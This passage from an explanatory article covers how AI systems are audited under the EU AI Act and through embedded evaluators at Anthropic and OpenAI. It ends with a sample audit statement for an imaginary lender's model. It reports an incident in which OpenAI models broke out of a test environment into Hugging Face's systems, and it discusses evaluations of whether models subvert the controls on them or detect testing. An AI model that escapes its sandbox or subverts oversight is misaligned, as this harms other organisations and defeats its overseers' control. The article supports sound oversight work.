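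The logged events must be relevant to purposes such as identifying risks and monitoring the system. For most systems, however, the 2024 text doesn't specify what an entry must contain. A lender could probably comply without recording the full input, the model version or the random seed. The log might then show that the lender refused an applicant, but not help an auditor find out what would have happened if the applicant had had a different name.

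These duties don't apply yet. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that systems in fields such as employment and access to essential services now have until 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and systems built into regulated products have until 2 August 2028.

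The 2024 text allows market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce the rules, to obtain a high-risk system's source code on two conditions. The code must be necessary to assess whether the system complies, and tests and checks based on the provider's data and documents must have been exhausted or proved insufficient. This provision does not give private auditors a right to the code.

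Source code also reveals less about a neural network than about an ordinary program. It can show which inputs the software passes to the model and how the sampler works, which matters for several claims in the table. But the code specifies only the arithmetic, and what the model learned is stored in the weights.

The European Commission has much stronger powers over general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, and has been able to enforce the rules for them since 2 August 2026. Under *Article 92*, in the Commission's consolidated text, its AI Office may evaluate a model to assess compliance when the information it has requested is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to the model through an interface or other technical means, including source code. It can fine a provider that refuses.

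The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (20 July 2026) gives the details. The access has to be appropriate to the aims of the evaluation, and may include the weights, the servers that host the model, and everything the provider's own employees can use. It may also include the ability "to inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model". Activation patching fits that description, so the Commission can demand the access needed for an internal experiment.

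The Commission may require the provider to switch off logging that could track the Commission's access. This makes it harder for the company to learn what the tests are and prepare for them, although the model may still detect that it is being tested. In urgent cases with a risk of serious damage, the Commission can also keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. It can do this based on a preliminary finding that the provider broke the law, before an evaluation has settled the matter.

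### Evaluators inside the laboratories

American companies have begun to grant deeper access voluntarily. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes two early cases. In March 2026, one member of the evaluation organisation METR spent three weeks testing some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

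The investigators at OpenAI couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so many records that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. So although they were on site, they were more like someone with a deployment log than someone with the weights. They could look for what the agents under investigation had done, but they couldn't test an explanation by rerunning the model with a changed prompt, as Anthropic did with the PyPI transcript.

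Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that the company had started giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can still require the team to remove certain sensitive findings.

OpenAI followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as outside assessors. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive.

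Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims that Apollo is to assess. They need quite different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Training did not incentivise subversion | Training data and records of what training rewarded |
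| Strong evaluations do not elicit subversion | Input experiments, with the usual limit that they cover only the tested situations |
| Models have not attempted subversion during internal use | Complete logs of internal use, and a way of recognising attempts |
| Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable | Tests on models known to subvert, since real cases may be rare or absent |

In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had interpreted the assessment's full scope as "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI calls this a mischaracterisation. If Meinke is right, Apollo could say something about the first claim for that part of training, but very little about internal use. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) quotes outside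 researchers who fear that the limits could prevent a definitive finding.

According to the passages Mowshowitz quotes, the publication terms let OpenAI ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. But Apollo may tell readers when OpenAI has declined to confirm something, and how redactions affect its conclusions. This is valuable because readers who know that evidence is missing can at least give the conclusion less weight.

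American law requires little of this. Charnock and colleagues cite an Illinois measure, SB 315, that requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with its safety rules. Such an audit checks whether a company follows its procedures and may involve no experiments on a model.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive proposes federal legislation with five elements: embedded evaluators, risk assessments, testing and auditing, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and a slower pace of frontier development (Amodei, 2026). Congress has not adopted the proposal. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that federal AI legislation has largely stalled, but that this could change when Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027.

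### A model audit statement

Auditors will have very different kinds of access until the law settles what they may see. Casper and colleagues conclude that interpreting an audit properly requires knowing the auditor's access and methods. An audit statement should therefore describe both, along with the explanations that the evidence does not rule out.

The lender in the example below is imaginary. Its model gives a one-word decision and is supposed to be deterministic. The auditor has September's log and can submit applications to the model, but has no weights, activations or training documents.

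| Part | Statement |
|---|---|
| Claim | In version 4.2 of the model, changing only the postcode, from district A to district B, changes the decision on 1.2% of applications like those of September 2026 (plus or minus 0.4 percentage points). The approval rate is 0.8 points higher with a postcode in A (plus or minus 0.4). |
| Evidence | The auditor drew 3,000 applications at random from the 120,000 in the log. The auditor submitted each one with both postcodes, in random order, and then repeated every submission. The model approved 30 applications only with postcode A and 6 only with postcode B. Repeated submissions always gave the same decision. |
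| Assumptions the auditor checked | The log is complete: all 60 applications that the auditor planted in September appeared in it. The model is deterministic: no repeated submission gave a different decision. |
| Assumptions the auditor did not check | The test interface ran the same version as the lender's website, with the same unlogged inputs, if any. The model treated test applications like real ones. The lender could not recognise the planted applications. |
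| Explanations not excluded | The model may respond to the postcode itself, or to something it associates with the postcode, such as income or ethnicity. It may apply a small general penalty that matters only in borderline cases, or a large one to a few kinds of applicant. Where the decision stayed the same, the model may still use postcode internally. |
| Claims the evidence does not support | That the model discriminates by ethnicity. That postcode has an equally small effect on kinds of applicant missing from September's log. That the model has no hidden trigger. That any of these results hold for a later version. |
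| Evidence that would narrow the explanations | Applications that vary income and postcode separately. The lender's records of what it trained the model to predict. A patching experiment, run by the lender to the auditor's specification, on the activations that carry information about ethnicity. |
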